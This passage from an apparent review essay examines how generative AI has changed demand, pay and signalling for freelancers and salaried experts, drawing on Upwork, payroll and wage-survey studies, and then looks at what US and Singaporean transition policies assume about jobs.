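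To measure how much each group added to the prediction, they used Shapley values, which average a group's contribution over every order in which the groups could enter the model. Suppose the average freelancer wins 2 contracts a quarter. For one translator, a model that uses only her qualifications predicts 3 contracts, a model that uses only her price predicts 2.5, and a model that uses both predicts 3.4. Her qualifications add 1 contract if they enter first and 0.9 if they enter after price, so their contribution is the mean of the two, 0.95. Price contributes 0.45 by the same method. The two contributions sum to 1.4, the difference between her predicted 3.4 contracts and the average of 2.

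Siddiq and Zhang then compared how these contributions changed after ChatGPT's release in occupations with different exposure to AI. In translation, the most exposed work, the contribution of human capital signals fell by about 7.8 percent relative to unexposed work such as audio production, while the contribution of price rose by about 1.1 percent. Self-description, credentials and reputation fell by nearly the same amount (2.8, 2.4 and 2.9 percent). In the last four quarters, the combined contribution of these signals fell by 10.1 percent and that of price rose by 1.8 percent.

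The 7.8 percent figure is only limited evidence that clients care less about quality. As Siddiq and Zhang point out, the contributions have to add up to predicted demand, and contracts in the most exposed work fell by about 7 percent, so the contributions had to fall by roughly that much in total. A profile also shows the freelancer's occupation. If clients hire fewer translators, the word "translator" starts to predict fewer contracts, and the contribution of profile text falls even if the remaining clients care about quality as much as before. The rise in price's contribution is harder to explain this way, but it is small.

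Siddiq and Zhang split freelancers into halves by how strong their signals had been before ChatGPT. The stronger half's lead in contracts shrank by 6.2 percent more in the most exposed work than in unexposed work, and by 10.3 percent more in the final year. They also split freelancers by hourly rate. By the final year, contracts won by expensive freelancers in the most exposed work had fallen 7.9 percent relative to those won by cheaper ones, although the estimate for the whole period is too imprecise to rule out no change. If clients had started to treat a high price as a sign of quality, demand would have shifted toward expensive freelancers. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI* describes the result as a 7.9 percent increase in contracts won by cheaper freelancers, but the relative change could also come from expensive freelancers losing work.

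Neither comparison is convincing alone. To check them, Siddiq and Zhang shuffled the exposure scores among 102 kinds of work 2,000 times and repeated the analysis. For the final year, about 17 percent of the shuffles produced at least as large a change in the gap between strong and weak profiles as the real scores did, and about 12 percent did so for the gap between expensive and cheap freelancers. Only 0.5 percent narrowed both gaps by as much. Together, the two results are fairly good evidence that clients in exposed fields now care less about skill and more about price.

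Siddiq and Zhang also saw each profile only once, in March 2026, so a freelancer who rewrote their profile in 2024 appears in the 2021 data with the new text. This probably matters little for degrees and past jobs. The researchers rebuilt reputations from earlier contracts, and posted rates have a 0.85 correlation with what freelancers charged per hour before ChatGPT. A larger problem is that the data leave out people who closed their accounts and everyone who joined after 2022. That excludes anyone who trained recently and then started freelancing, and these newcomers may have won some of the contracts that established freelancers lost.

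### Top freelancers and falling prices

An earlier study of Upwork, *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024), followed about 80,000 freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023 and also found that a strong record offered little protection. After ChatGPT's release, writers, editors and proofreaders won 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 percent less than freelancers in less affected occupations. Designers and illustrators had almost identical losses after the release of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. Graphic design counts as completely unexposed in Siddiq and Zhang's exposure scores, so their comparison group includes people whom AI had already hurt, and their estimates are probably too small.

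Hui and colleagues measured freelancers' quality in six ways, including past earnings, success rate and hourly rate, and found no sign that better ones lost less. Freelancers who had earned more in the past seem to have lost more, but many of the estimates are not statistically significant, and the researchers call this evidence only "suggestive".

Hui and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Weaker freelancers may have used AI more and caught up. Top freelancers charged more and did not cut their prices much when a cheap substitute appeared. Top freelancers may also have done different kinds of jobs, which AI could replace more easily. The first two reasons would make it less worthwhile to train to become a top writer, but the effect of the third would depend on which jobs the training prepared someone for. Hui and colleagues had no data on who used AI, so they could not tell which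 reason was right.

Learning to use AI may not solve the problem either. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study based on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, describes how clients can end up with the benefit of faster work. Suppose a writer charges $60 for an article that takes three hours, and AI cuts the time to one hour. As long as few clients know this, she can earn $60 an hour. Once clients use the same tools and know how long the work takes, they may offer $20. Her hourly pay is then the same as before, but she needs three times as many articles to fill her week.

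### Crowding into programming

Many freelancers responded by looking for work in other fields. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) describes a shift among gig workers from "learning as growth" to "learning as survival", in which people study to stay employable this month rather than to develop over several years.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, measured how ChatGPT affected competition for freelance work, using 1.6 million jobs posted on a large platform between September 2021 and August 2023. In fields close to what ChatGPT could do, job postings fell by 22 percent relative to other fields. Bids fell by only 17 percent, and the average job attracted about 14 percent more bids.

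Programming became especially crowded. Postings for programming jobs fell about as much as postings in other exposed fields, but bids fell by only about 9 percent, compared with 24 percent elsewhere. The number of bids per programming job therefore rose by about a fifth. A job that once attracted ten bids would now attract twelve, and the average bidder's chance of winning it would fall from 10 to about 8 percent. Freelancers applying to more jobs may explain some of this, since AI can write a proposal in seconds. But Liu and colleagues also followed individual freelancers and found that existing users had moved towards programming, with no comparable surge of new users.

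Freelancers who stayed in exposed fields lost about 21 percent of their monthly earnings relative to those in other fields, while those who moved towards programming earned about 12 percent more per bid and had no significant loss in total earnings. But there is no sign that the extra bidders led clients to post more programming jobs, so many of the jobs they won would probably have gone to other programmers. A survey of only the movers would miss this effect and could overstate the benefit of teaching everyone to program. The movers had also chosen to move, and most of the shift came from people with good ratings or earnings before ChatGPT, so an average trainee should expect less.

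*Worker Repositioning and Technological Change* found a partly different pattern in who moves. Freelancers with more AI exposure left their old fields and bid for higher-value contracts, but highly skilled freelancers were less likely to do either. The difference may come from how the studies define skill. Liu and colleagues used ratings and past earnings, which a person can build up through simple work. An earlier version of the other study used the skill level of a freelancer's past jobs, according to an article in Knowledge at Wharton. A good track record may help someone enter a new field, while specialised expertise gives them a reason to stay where it is useful.

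The earlier version also found more people bidding for software and data work, which supports Liu and colleagues' account of crowding. But it reported that established freelancers in those fields bid for proportionally fewer jobs worth over $1,000, so it is less clear whether freelancers who face more competition tend to move to higher-value or lower-value jobs.

### More hours at about the same rate

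Crowding would matter less if AI created enough new work. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a report by OpenAI and Upwork, found some evidence that AI creates work. It compared job postings that involved AI with others in the same category and month. Fixed-price projects involving AI had budgets about 52 percent larger. Hourly contracts involving AI had about 41 percent more hours of work in their first 90 days, but the posted hourly rate was only 1.5 percent higher.

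On these figures, a freelancer who would have worked 100 hours at $40 instead works 141 hours at $40.60, and earns about $5,725 rather than $4,000. Learning to do AI-related work could help someone who is short of work, but it hardly changes their hourly rate. The comparison does not show that clients spent more overall, because a client might have combined two smaller projects into one.

Chin and colleagues also found that demand moved between fields. Over two years, postings for content writing fell more than twice as fast as postings overall, while those for video and animation grew by about a third relative to the rest of the platform. These shifts followed a change in technology, so they do not show whether clients would post more jobs in a field if more people trained for it.

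### When every application looks good

Freelancers also compete through their applications, and AI has made good ones easy to produce. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied programming jobs on Freelancer.com, where applicants submit a short letter and a bid. They used a language model to score how closely each letter fitted the job, and click data to measure how long the applicant spent on it.

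Before ChatGPT, a letter that was one standard deviation more tailored improved an applicant's chances as much as a $26 cut in their bid (bids ranged from $30 to $250). Employers had good reason to value such letters, because applicants who put in more effort wrote more tailored letters and were also more likely to complete the job successfully. After the spread of language models, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted whether the freelancer would finish the job. Among letters written with the platform's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort. Siddiq and Zhang cite a similar result from *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), in which an AI tool made letters more tailored but weakened the link between tailoring and a reply from the employer.

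Galdin and Silbert modeled the market before ChatGPT to estimate who gains and who loses when cover letters stop being informative. In the model, as in Spence's theory, more able workers find it easier to send a good signal. Galdin and Silbert then removed the letters from the model, so employers could see only bids and public information such as ratings.

| Outcome in the model | Change when letters disappear |
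|---|---|
| Jobs won by the ablest fifth of freelancers | Fall 19% |
| Jobs won by the least able fifth | Rise 14% |
| Average pay | Falls 5% |
| Share of postings that lead to a hire | Falls 1.5% |
| Freelancers' total benefit, after their costs | Falls 4% |
| Employers' total benefit, after what they pay | Rises less than 1% |
| Combined benefit | Falls 1% |

When employers cannot recognise ability, they choose more by price, and able freelancers lose work because they tend to ask for higher pay. Ratings and other public information are a poor substitute for cover letters, since they account for only about 3 percent of the variation in ability that Galdin and Silbert estimated.

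When everyone in the model stops writing application letters, the combined benefit falls, because matching able people to jobs was worth slightly more than the time the letters took. Positional competition can look wasteful when people write dozens of letters for jobs that go to someone else, but ending it can leave people worse off if nothing replaces the information the letters provided. The real loss could be smaller than in the model, because employers might set a short paid test instead, and AI may also make weaker freelancers better at the job, an effect deliberately left out of the simulation.

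AI can make ability harder or easier to recognise, depending on the applicant. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) reports experiments in hiring and startup investing. When applicants could use ChatGPT, evaluators became 4 to 9 percent less accurate at identifying the experts among them. But accuracy improved for applicants from non-English-speaking countries, because ChatGPT helped experts in this group more than non-experts. Weak English had probably been hiding the experts' ability. AI could therefore make training more valuable for a programmer who writes English badly, by helping them show what they know.

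### Do credentials gain or lose weight?

An employer who no longer trusts letters or work samples may look at degrees instead. Chen and Meng (2026), in *When AI Levels the Playing Field*, built a model that predicts this. An employer estimates an applicant's ability by combining a direct assessment with the average ability of people who have the same credential:

expected ability = ρ × assessment + (1 − ρ) × average for that credential

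Here ρ is the reliability of the assessment, from 0 to 1. Suppose two applicants both score 80, and the average ability is 70 for people with a degree and 50 for people without one. If ρ is 0.8, the employer estimates the graduate's ability at 78 and the other applicant's at 74. If AI makes everyone's work look similar and ρ falls to 0.3, the estimates become 73 and 59. The degree now adds 14 points to the employer's estimate instead of 4, and credential inflation follows as more people get one.

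Chen and Meng say nobody has tested this prediction for AI, and they call it the weakest part of their argument. It also doesn't follow from their basic model, in which AI adds the same amount to everyone's output. If one worker produces 10 reports and another 6, and AI adds 10 to each, they still differ by four reports. An employer who can measure output as precisely as before can still tell them apart. The prediction requires the extra assumption that ability becomes harder to detect as total output rises.

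Siddiq and Zhang's results suggest the opposite, since credentials lost weight on Upwork along with the other signals. The two are compatible because AI can affect both how well employers can judge ability and how much ability is worth. The table continues the example, assuming that employers pay for each point of expected ability.

| | Reliability of the assessment (ρ) | Value of one point of ability | Extra pay for a degree |
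|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.8 | $100 | $400 |
| AI makes ability harder to see | 0.3 | $100 | $1,400 |
| AI also makes ability matter less | 0.3 | $20 | $280 |

In this example, the degree matters more to clients unless a point of ability becomes worth less than about $29. Chen and Meng's prediction fits work in which ability is still important but hard to observe. Siddiq and Zhang's finding fits work in which AI has made the difference between strong and weak workers too small for clients to pay much for it.

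However, the freelance data do not establish that this is why credentials lost weight. Galdin and Silbert's model also produces a shift towards cheaper freelancers, even though ability matters as much as ever. Employers in the model choose by price because they have lost one source of information about ability and the remaining sources are weak. Clients on Upwork might likewise care about quality but be unable to recognise it. Siddiq and Zhang also combined degrees, past jobs and portfolios in a single measure, so degrees could have gained weight while portfolios, which AI can now help to fill, lost more.

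### From freelance work to salaried jobs

Siddiq and Zhang think that salaried workers could also become more interchangeable, but that freelancers are especially at risk because their work comes in separate pieces, each with a clear result. Hui and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply to ordinary employment, where jobs combine many tasks and firms have stronger reasons to hire skilled people.

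Hiring the wrong person also tends to cost more in conventional employment. A client who dislikes a $100 logo can hire someone else the next day, but a company that hires a weak accountant may pay a salary for months before anyone finds the mistakes. Ability therefore keeps more of its value in accounting, where a short test is also less likely to reveal it. Both conditions make it more likely that employers will rely more on credentials, as Chen and Meng predict. In licensed occupations, the law also prevents employers from ignoring qualifications, however good an applicant's work is.

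A surplus of applicants lowers prices on Upwork, but in salaried jobs where a pay scale keeps applicants from undercutting one another, it could lead employers to ask for another certificate instead. Salaried translators and copywriters are closer to the freelance case, because their employers can compare their salaries with what a freelancer would charge for the same work.

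## Evidence from payrolls, wage surveys, job adverts and registers

AI could reduce the number of salaried expert jobs, or leave those jobs in place but lower what employers pay for skill. US data up to June 2026 show signs of both. The pay premium for schooling has fallen slightly in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment in those occupations has kept rising, but employers have hired fewer beginners. Economists disagree about how much AI contributed to these changes.

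### The price of schooling and experience

*Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) tested whether AI has changed how much schooling and experience raise pay. School mostly teaches knowledge that can be written down, and AI now supplies much of it cheaply. Work also teaches judgment that nobody has written down, such as which clients need closer attention. An extra year of school should therefore raise pay by less than before, while experience might raise it by more.

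Levy Yeyati and colleagues use 655,919 wage records from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of American households, from January 2018 to June 2026. They rank occupations by how much the abilities each job requires overlap with what AI can do, using an index built before ChatGPT. They keep only the top quarter, which includes software developers, financial managers and lawyers, and the bottom quarter, which includes truck drivers, construction labourers and waiters.

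In both groups, they estimated how much more people earned for each extra year of schooling, holding occupation and experience constant. They compared how this return changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Subtracting the change in the bottom quarter from the change in the top quarter removes the effect of anything that altered the return everywhere.

In exposed occupations, a year of schooling raised pay by 7.5 log points (roughly 7.5 percent) before ChatGPT's release and by 6.9 afterwards. In unexposed occupations, the return to a year of schooling stayed at 1.7 log points. The full estimate is a fall of 0.55 log points, or about 7 percent of the original return.

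Suppose two financial managers have the same experience, but one has four more years of schooling. If the manager with less schooling earns $60,000, the other would earn about $81,000 at the old return to schooling and about $79,200 at the new one. The advantage would shrink from about $21,000 to $19,200 a year.

The return to experience rose for workers early in their careers and fell for those late in their careers. An extra year of experience now adds 0.26 log points more to pay than it used to for someone three years out of education, and 0.12 log points less for someone 25 years out. Levy Yeyati and colleagues suggest that AI made practical judgment more valuable but displaced some of the methods older workers know.

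These estimates measure the extra pay from each additional year of experience, not the level of pay, so they don't show that beginners are better off. When pay rises more steeply at the start, the gap between a newcomer and a colleague with ten years' experience widens, in this case by about 2.3 log points. The study estimates that a college graduate with 15 years' experience in an exposed occupation earns about 3 percent less than they otherwise would have. The same equation implies a shortfall of about 6 percent for a graduate who has just started.

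### How fragile the estimate is

Until March 2023, the survey capped very high earnings at $2,884.61 a week. It then began replacing them with an average for top earners, partway through the study period. Earnings are masked in one of these ways in 11.5 percent of records in exposed occupations, but only 0.7 percent in unexposed ones. In their main estimate, Levy Yeyati and colleagues treat the recorded wage for these workers as a minimum. When they took the new averages at face value instead, the fall in the return to schooling shrank from 0.55 to 0.09 log points.

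They object that this check gives every top earner in a given month the same wage, which hides any advantage the more educated among them have. A fairer check, which applies the old cap to all months, gives a fall of 0.53, so the change in the survey's rules probably did not create the result. The estimate still depends on an assumption about how wages above the cap are distributed, because the researchers cannot see those wages.

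Another check compared the second-lowest quarter of occupations by exposure with the lowest. AI should have had fairly little effect in either, yet the return to schooling in the more exposed quarter fell by about as much as in the main comparison. The gap in returns between these two quarters had been narrowing since before ChatGPT, whereas the gap in the main comparison had been stable. Even so, a fall of this size can evidently happen when AI has little effect.

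The timing also fits poorly with AI as the cause. The fall was largest, at 0.91 log points, in the first year after ChatGPT's release, but one would expect an effect of AI to grow as the technology improved and more people used it at work.

The results for experience vary more with the method. A different index of AI exposure gives a similar fall in the return to schooling, 0.42 log points, but a much weaker rise in the return to early experience. The late-career fall may have begun before ChatGPT. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also cite a working paper by Absawy that reports a rising education premium. It uses the same survey but treats the hidden wages differently. The return to schooling has probably fallen, but a reasonable change of method could almost eliminate the estimated fall.

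### Fewer jobs for beginners

The best-known evidence on the number of jobs comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that stayed in ADP's records from January 2021 to June 2026. In the August 2026 version, they find no general loss of jobs to AI. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment rose by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 6 percent across the whole sample.

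Young workers did much worse. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. The same calculation with data to July 2025 gave 15 percent. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the exposed occupations grew by about 10 percent.

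Employers reduced the number of young workers mostly by hiring fewer of them, not by dismissing more. The losses were greatest in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to Anthropic's Claude. In occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work, young workers' employment did not fall in the same way, and older workers' employment tended to rise.

For someone deciding whether to train, the number of openings for beginners matters more than the size of the occupation, which can grow simply because experienced people stay longer.

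The 19 percent figure may overstate AI's effect, because exposed occupations employ more graduates, and anything that hurt young graduates in general would look like an effect of AI. In the study's main regression, employment of young workers grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap halved to 9 points. They argue that this adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, since AI is good at what colleges teach. Both interpretations are reasonable, and we cannot tell from the study which is right.

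The payroll sample also differs from the country's workforce. The table compares it with the American Community Survey, a large government survey, from 2022 to 2024. Each figure is young workers' employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations minus that in the least exposed fifth.

| Sector | Payroll sample | Government survey |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13 points | −2 points |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23 points | −21 points |
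| Education, health and public administration | −7 points | +25 points |

The survey's overall figure is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The two sources give very similar results for private office work but different results for schools, hospitals and government. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explain part of the difference. But if the survey is broadly right, entry-level jobs may have moved more than they disappeared, with some of the young people whom banks and software firms no longer hire finding similar work in hospitals or public offices.

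### Firms that adopted AI

Comparing occupations makes it hard to separate the effects of AI from those of everything else that distinguishes office work. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) compared firms instead. The latest version, from May 2026, uses the résumés of 65 million American workers at more than 280,000 firms. They counted a firm as having adopted AI if it had advertised for "GenAI integrators", whose job is to put AI to use in the business.

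Junior employment declined sharply at firms that adopted AI. According to AI World's description of the study's 2025 version, junior hiring there slowed from early 2023 while senior employment continued to grow. The effect was strongest for people with middling educational backgrounds. This does not fit a simple job queue, in which a firm that needs fewer people should turn away the least educated first. The firms may have kept hiring the best-qualified beginners for their ability and the least qualified because they cost less.

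Firms choose whether to adopt AI, however, and a firm that advertises for an AI integrator may already have planned to hire fewer juniors. A fall in junior hiring at adopting firms can also overstate the loss of junior jobs across the economy if competitors hire the people those firms turn away.

Danish records show much less disruption. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to monthly government records up to December 2024. Most employers in these occupations had introduced chatbots, and workers said they were more productive. But Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out effects larger than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's release. An abstract under the study's earlier title, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reports the same for early-career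 jobs and intensive chatbot users.

AI did change people's work. Employers created new tasks, such as checking AI's output and fitting it into existing systems. Some people who used chatbots moved to better-paid occupations where chatbots were more useful, but too few did so to raise average earnings.

The Danish and American results conflict less than they seem to. The Danish records stop 18 months before the American payroll data, and the American gap has widened since. Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, also note that early-career employment did fall in Denmark, but firms using AI mostly rearranged tasks and did not cut staff. Something other than AI may have caused the fall. Alternatively, employers may have become cautious about hiring beginners whether or not they had adopted chatbots, in which case comparing adopters with other firms would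 miss the effect.

### Interest rates and remote work

The main rival explanation is that higher interest rates made firms stop hiring. The US Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found, in a paper summarised by Brookings, that job adverts fell more in AI-exposed occupations but that the fall started in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. They argue that the timing fits interest rates better than AI.

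Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction work, tend to have little exposure to AI. Their 18-point gap is almost unchanged when they account for this sensitivity. The gap also kept widening after interest rates peaked and began to fall, and experienced workers in the same occupations were largely unaffected.

The measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected software firms. However, the gap remains even without technology firms and computer occupations. Job adverts also fall before employment does, so a drop in adverts in 2022 could explain some of the fall in young people's employment in 2023. It is a much less plausible explanation for a gap that was still growing in 2026.

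The pandemic further complicates the timing. Young people's employment in exposed occupations, relative to unexposed ones, rose 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020, then returned to about that level by November 2022. It has since fallen another 17 points. The end of the pandemic boom can explain the return to the 2018–2019 level, but not the long fall below it.

Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation. In *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026) found that adverts for junior posts in exposed occupations fell more than adverts for senior ones, as the AI explanation predicts. But the difference emerged in 2021–22, did not shift when ChatGPT appeared, and is explained by how well the jobs already suited remote work. Firms may hire fewer beginners for remote teams because beginners are difficult to train from a distance. In the payroll data,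 however, allowing for remote work reduces the gap only from 18 points to 15. The two studies use different kinds of data, and neither result refutes the other.

Interest rates are therefore a poor explanation for what has happened since 2024, but remote work and AI could both be responsible. The cause matters less to a trainee than how long the shortage of openings will last.

### A hiring freeze that may end

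Friebel and colleagues built a model in which AI causes a sharp fall in junior hiring that later reverses. Each firm in the model has a fixed number of tasks, and some juniors become seniors as they learn.

In an invented example, a firm has 120 tasks a week. A senior can do four and a junior two, so 15 seniors and 30 juniors do them all. AI then makes everyone 50 percent faster, so a senior can do six tasks and a junior three. The 15 seniors now do 90 tasks, which leaves work for only 10 juniors, down from 30. As seniors retire, their number falls to 10 and junior posts recover to 20, which restores the firm's old proportions.

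If junior hiring falls far enough, the recovery can overshoot, because a firm that trained few juniors during the freeze later runs short of seniors and has to hire more juniors than it normally needs. People who enter during the freeze become a "lost cohort", while those who enter after it benefit from the shortage. However, if AI mainly makes juniors learn faster, the firm permanently needs fewer juniors per senior, because it needs fewer trainees to replace the seniors who leave.

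This is a theory, and nobody can yet tell whether the American fall in junior hiring is the start of such a cycle. But it is a reason not to predict future openings from current ones. Closing courses for three years could leave employers short of experts later, and expanding them now could send more people into the worst years of the hiring freeze.

### Competition for the remaining openings

Openings become more crowded when vacancies fall relative to the number of people looking for work. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) compares the two in the United States. Since 2023, vacancies per job seeker have stayed below their pre-pandemic level in work where exposure to AI and demand for AI skills are both high, but have largely recovered in less exposed work. Relative to other groups, unemployed people from the AI-intensive jobs have also become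 slower to find work, while the risk of losing such a job has hardly changed.

Unemployment among workers in jobs more exposed to AI has risen from a low level. It is still lower than among workers in less exposed jobs, because workers in the more exposed jobs rarely lose them. Ahn and Carollo also report recent signs of recovery in hiring.

*Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether crowding lowers pay, using almost five million online job adverts from 2018 to 2024. The team used five language models to score each occupation's exposure to AI, then averaged exposure, advertised pay and required education for each neighbourhood.

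Where competition for jobs was low, advertised pay was higher in neighbourhoods with more AI-exposed work. This premium shrank as competition increased and turned negative just below the average level of competition. He et al. conclude that AI had left too few tasks for the number of skilled people competing for them. Freelance programmers faced similar crowding after ChatGPT's release.

The pattern is suggestive, but the estimates are too large to be credible as effects on pay. Taken literally, they imply that a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure goes with an 84 percent fall in pay where competition is one standard deviation above average. The estimates probably reflect other differences between neighbourhoods and years.

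A stronger test compares how advertised pay changed after ChatGPT's release in neighbourhoods with different levels of exposure to AI in 2018. Pay fell by about 14 percent for each standard deviation of exposure, even after the researchers allowed for China's regulation of technology firms, the pandemic and the property slump. But when He and colleagues tested whether pay fell more where competition had been fiercer, the difference was small and could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.436). The study therefore provides some evidence that AI lowered advertised pay in Beijing, but very little that crowding was the reason.

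The adverts also record the education employers asked for, not what the people they hired had. He et al. interpret rising requirements in exposed neighbourhoods as an inflow of talent, but higher requirements alongside lower pay could equally be credential inflation.

### Are expert posts fixed?

Employment in exposed occupations has grown, which counts against the simplest form of the pessimistic argument, that AI has already stopped the number of expert posts from rising. The evidence fits a narrower version better, in which only posts for beginners have stopped increasing. But whether the number of posts is fixed depends on how employers respond when more people qualify, and none of these studies compares places where different numbers of people trained.

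The most useful evidence is on beginners' pay, which weaker demand would normally push down. In the payroll data, hiring of young people fell, but starting pay for those who got jobs showed no clear relationship with exposure to AI. This fits Thurow's job queue model, in which applicants cannot get hired by accepting lower pay.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that wages may be slow to adjust, in which case the queue could shorten after a few years. They also suggest that two effects may be cancelling out, because in Autor and Thompson's framework automating expert tasks and automating easy ones move pay in opposite directions. The pay data Brynjolfsson and colleagues use leave out bonuses and shares, which employers may find easier to cut than salaries.

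A falling return to schooling is consistent with positional competition, since a qualification gives less of an advantage when more rivals have it. But the return would also fall if AI supplied knowledge that employers used to pay graduates for, even with a vacancy for every applicant. It could also fall if employers found a quicker way to judge ability and relied less on degrees. Positional competition also does not always lower the return, since the graduate premium rose in the earlier example of the town with analysts and clerks.

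The estimate by Levy Yeyati and colleagues also leaves out much of what people compete for, because it compares workers within the same occupation. Before ChatGPT, people in the exposed occupations earned nearly twice as much as those in the unexposed ones, and a degree often helps people enter the better-paid group. If schooling now raises pay less within an occupation but employers still require it for entry, a larger share of its value comes from getting a post that someone else wanted. Researchers would need records of rejected applicants to measure that share, and neither wage surveys nor payrolls contain them.

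## What transition policies assume about jobs

In 2026, American politicians, companies and think tanks published many plans for people who lose work to AI. Some would change who gets the existing expert jobs. Others would change how many of these jobs there are, how useful trained people are in them, or how people share income regardless of who has the jobs. Each kind of plan assumes something different about the demand for labour.

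| What the policy changes | Examples | What must be true of demand |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the posts | Careers advice, certificates, dropping degree requirements | Employers have posts they can't fill, or are choosing the wrong people |
| How useful the trained person is | Apprenticeships, courses designed with employers | Employers still want the skill when the course ends |
| The number of posts | Public hiring, shorter hours, taxes on automation | Somebody will pay for more people |
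| How people share income | Wage insurance, cash payments | Wage insurance needs other jobs to exist, but cash payments do not |

Many policies fit more than one row. An apprenticeship, for example, teaches a skill and also puts the apprentice ahead of other applicants.

### RAISE US

Former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, a Democrat, and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb, a Republican, launched the nonprofit RAISE US in June 2026, with more than half of a planned $1 billion already secured. The Rockefeller Foundation's launch statement, *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026), lists Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation as the main technology partners. Work is starting in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah.

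RAISE US wants more apprenticeships, and short credentials "mapped to real employer demand". An apprenticeship requires a vacancy, because an employer has to take the apprentice on. But a credential may not require one, since a hospital can say it values a certificate without having a post to fill. In Arkansas, RAISE US is supporting an AI system that guides students and job seekers towards courses and employers, which is closer to job-search help than to training.

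The organisation also wants public funding to reward jobs rather than enrolment, and it will judge itself by whether workers find and keep good jobs. This is better than counting certificates, but it doesn't measure whether trainees took jobs that others would have had. France also paid its counselling agencies by results, and that did not prevent displacement.

Transition policies also aim to give companies a reason to retrain staff instead of laying them off. When a bank moves ten clerks into compliance jobs, outsiders have ten fewer openings to apply for. But if the bank would otherwise have dismissed the clerks and hired ten outsiders, the same number of people have work either way, and retraining spares the clerks a spell of unemployment.

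RAISE US expects AI to make good training cheaper. This is a clear gain if the training makes people more productive in any job. But if the number of posts is fixed and the course only affects who gets them, cheaper training attracts more people and may save nothing overall. In the 100-post example, cutting the fee from $10,000 to $1,000 would make the course worthwhile for 5,000 people instead of 500, and total spending would still be $5 million.

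PYMNTS reports that the first $500 million has to last three to four years and that Holcomb thinks even $1 billion would not meet the need. At $13,000 a place, the average in Roodman and Massenkoff's review, $500 million would train about 38,000 people. If the training had the average effect found in that review, roughly 800 to 1,200 more of them would have jobs than without the training. By comparison, *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate that AI could eliminate as many as 25 million American jobs in five years. RAISE US could therefore do more good by finding out what works than by training people itself. Raimondo hopes Congress will later adopt ideas that the states have tested, so it would be useful if some of those tests also measured displacement.

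### Credits and certificates

Singapore's national training programme, SkillsFuture, ties some of its funding more closely to job vacancies than the rest. In 2016 the government gave every citizen aged 25 or over S$500 to spend on approved courses. In 2024 it added S$4,000 for everyone aged 40 or over. The larger credit covers only courses that the government expects to improve people's job prospects, but nobody needs a job offer to enrol.

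Under Singapore's Career Conversion Programmes, an employer usually hires someone from another field before they retrain, and the government pays part of their salary during the training. Every trainee hired this way has a job, but it isn't necessarily an additional job, because the employer might otherwise have hired someone who already had the skills.

Short AI certificates tend to be less closely tied to vacancies. In September 2025 OpenAI said it would certify ten million Americans in AI skills by 2030, a target for certificates rather than jobs. Digital Watch's *US agencies launch national AI workforce initiative* describes a federal plan to spend up to $224 million on as many as 56 hubs, or about $4 million each, to widen access to AI education and tools.

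A certificate held by ten million people gives none of them an advantage over the others, though it may put people without it at a disadvantage. But a short course can make people who already have jobs more productive. Althoff and Reichardt estimated that workers lose about a quarter of their output in adopting AI. A bookkeeper who learns in a week what would otherwise take months of trial and error produces more without taking anyone's job. The same course helps an unemployed bookkeeper only if a firm has a vacancy, or if bookkeeping becomes cheap enough that customers want much more of it.

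### Teaching skills that AI makes cheap

Training can also fail when nobody is competing for jobs, because employers may stop wanting the skill. *Training for Obsolescence?* models an education planner who sees that AI makes some skills easier to teach but does not foresee that AI will also reduce what employers pay for them.

Suppose an hour of programming lessons adds $10 to a student's future annual pay, and an hour of negotiation lessons adds $15. An AI tutor then doubles how much programming a student learns in an hour. At current wages, an hour of programming lessons is now worth $20 a year, so a planner moves teaching time from negotiation to programming. By the time the students graduate, AI has halved what employers pay for programming skill. The hour is worth $10 again, and every hour the planner moved costs each student $5 a year in pay.

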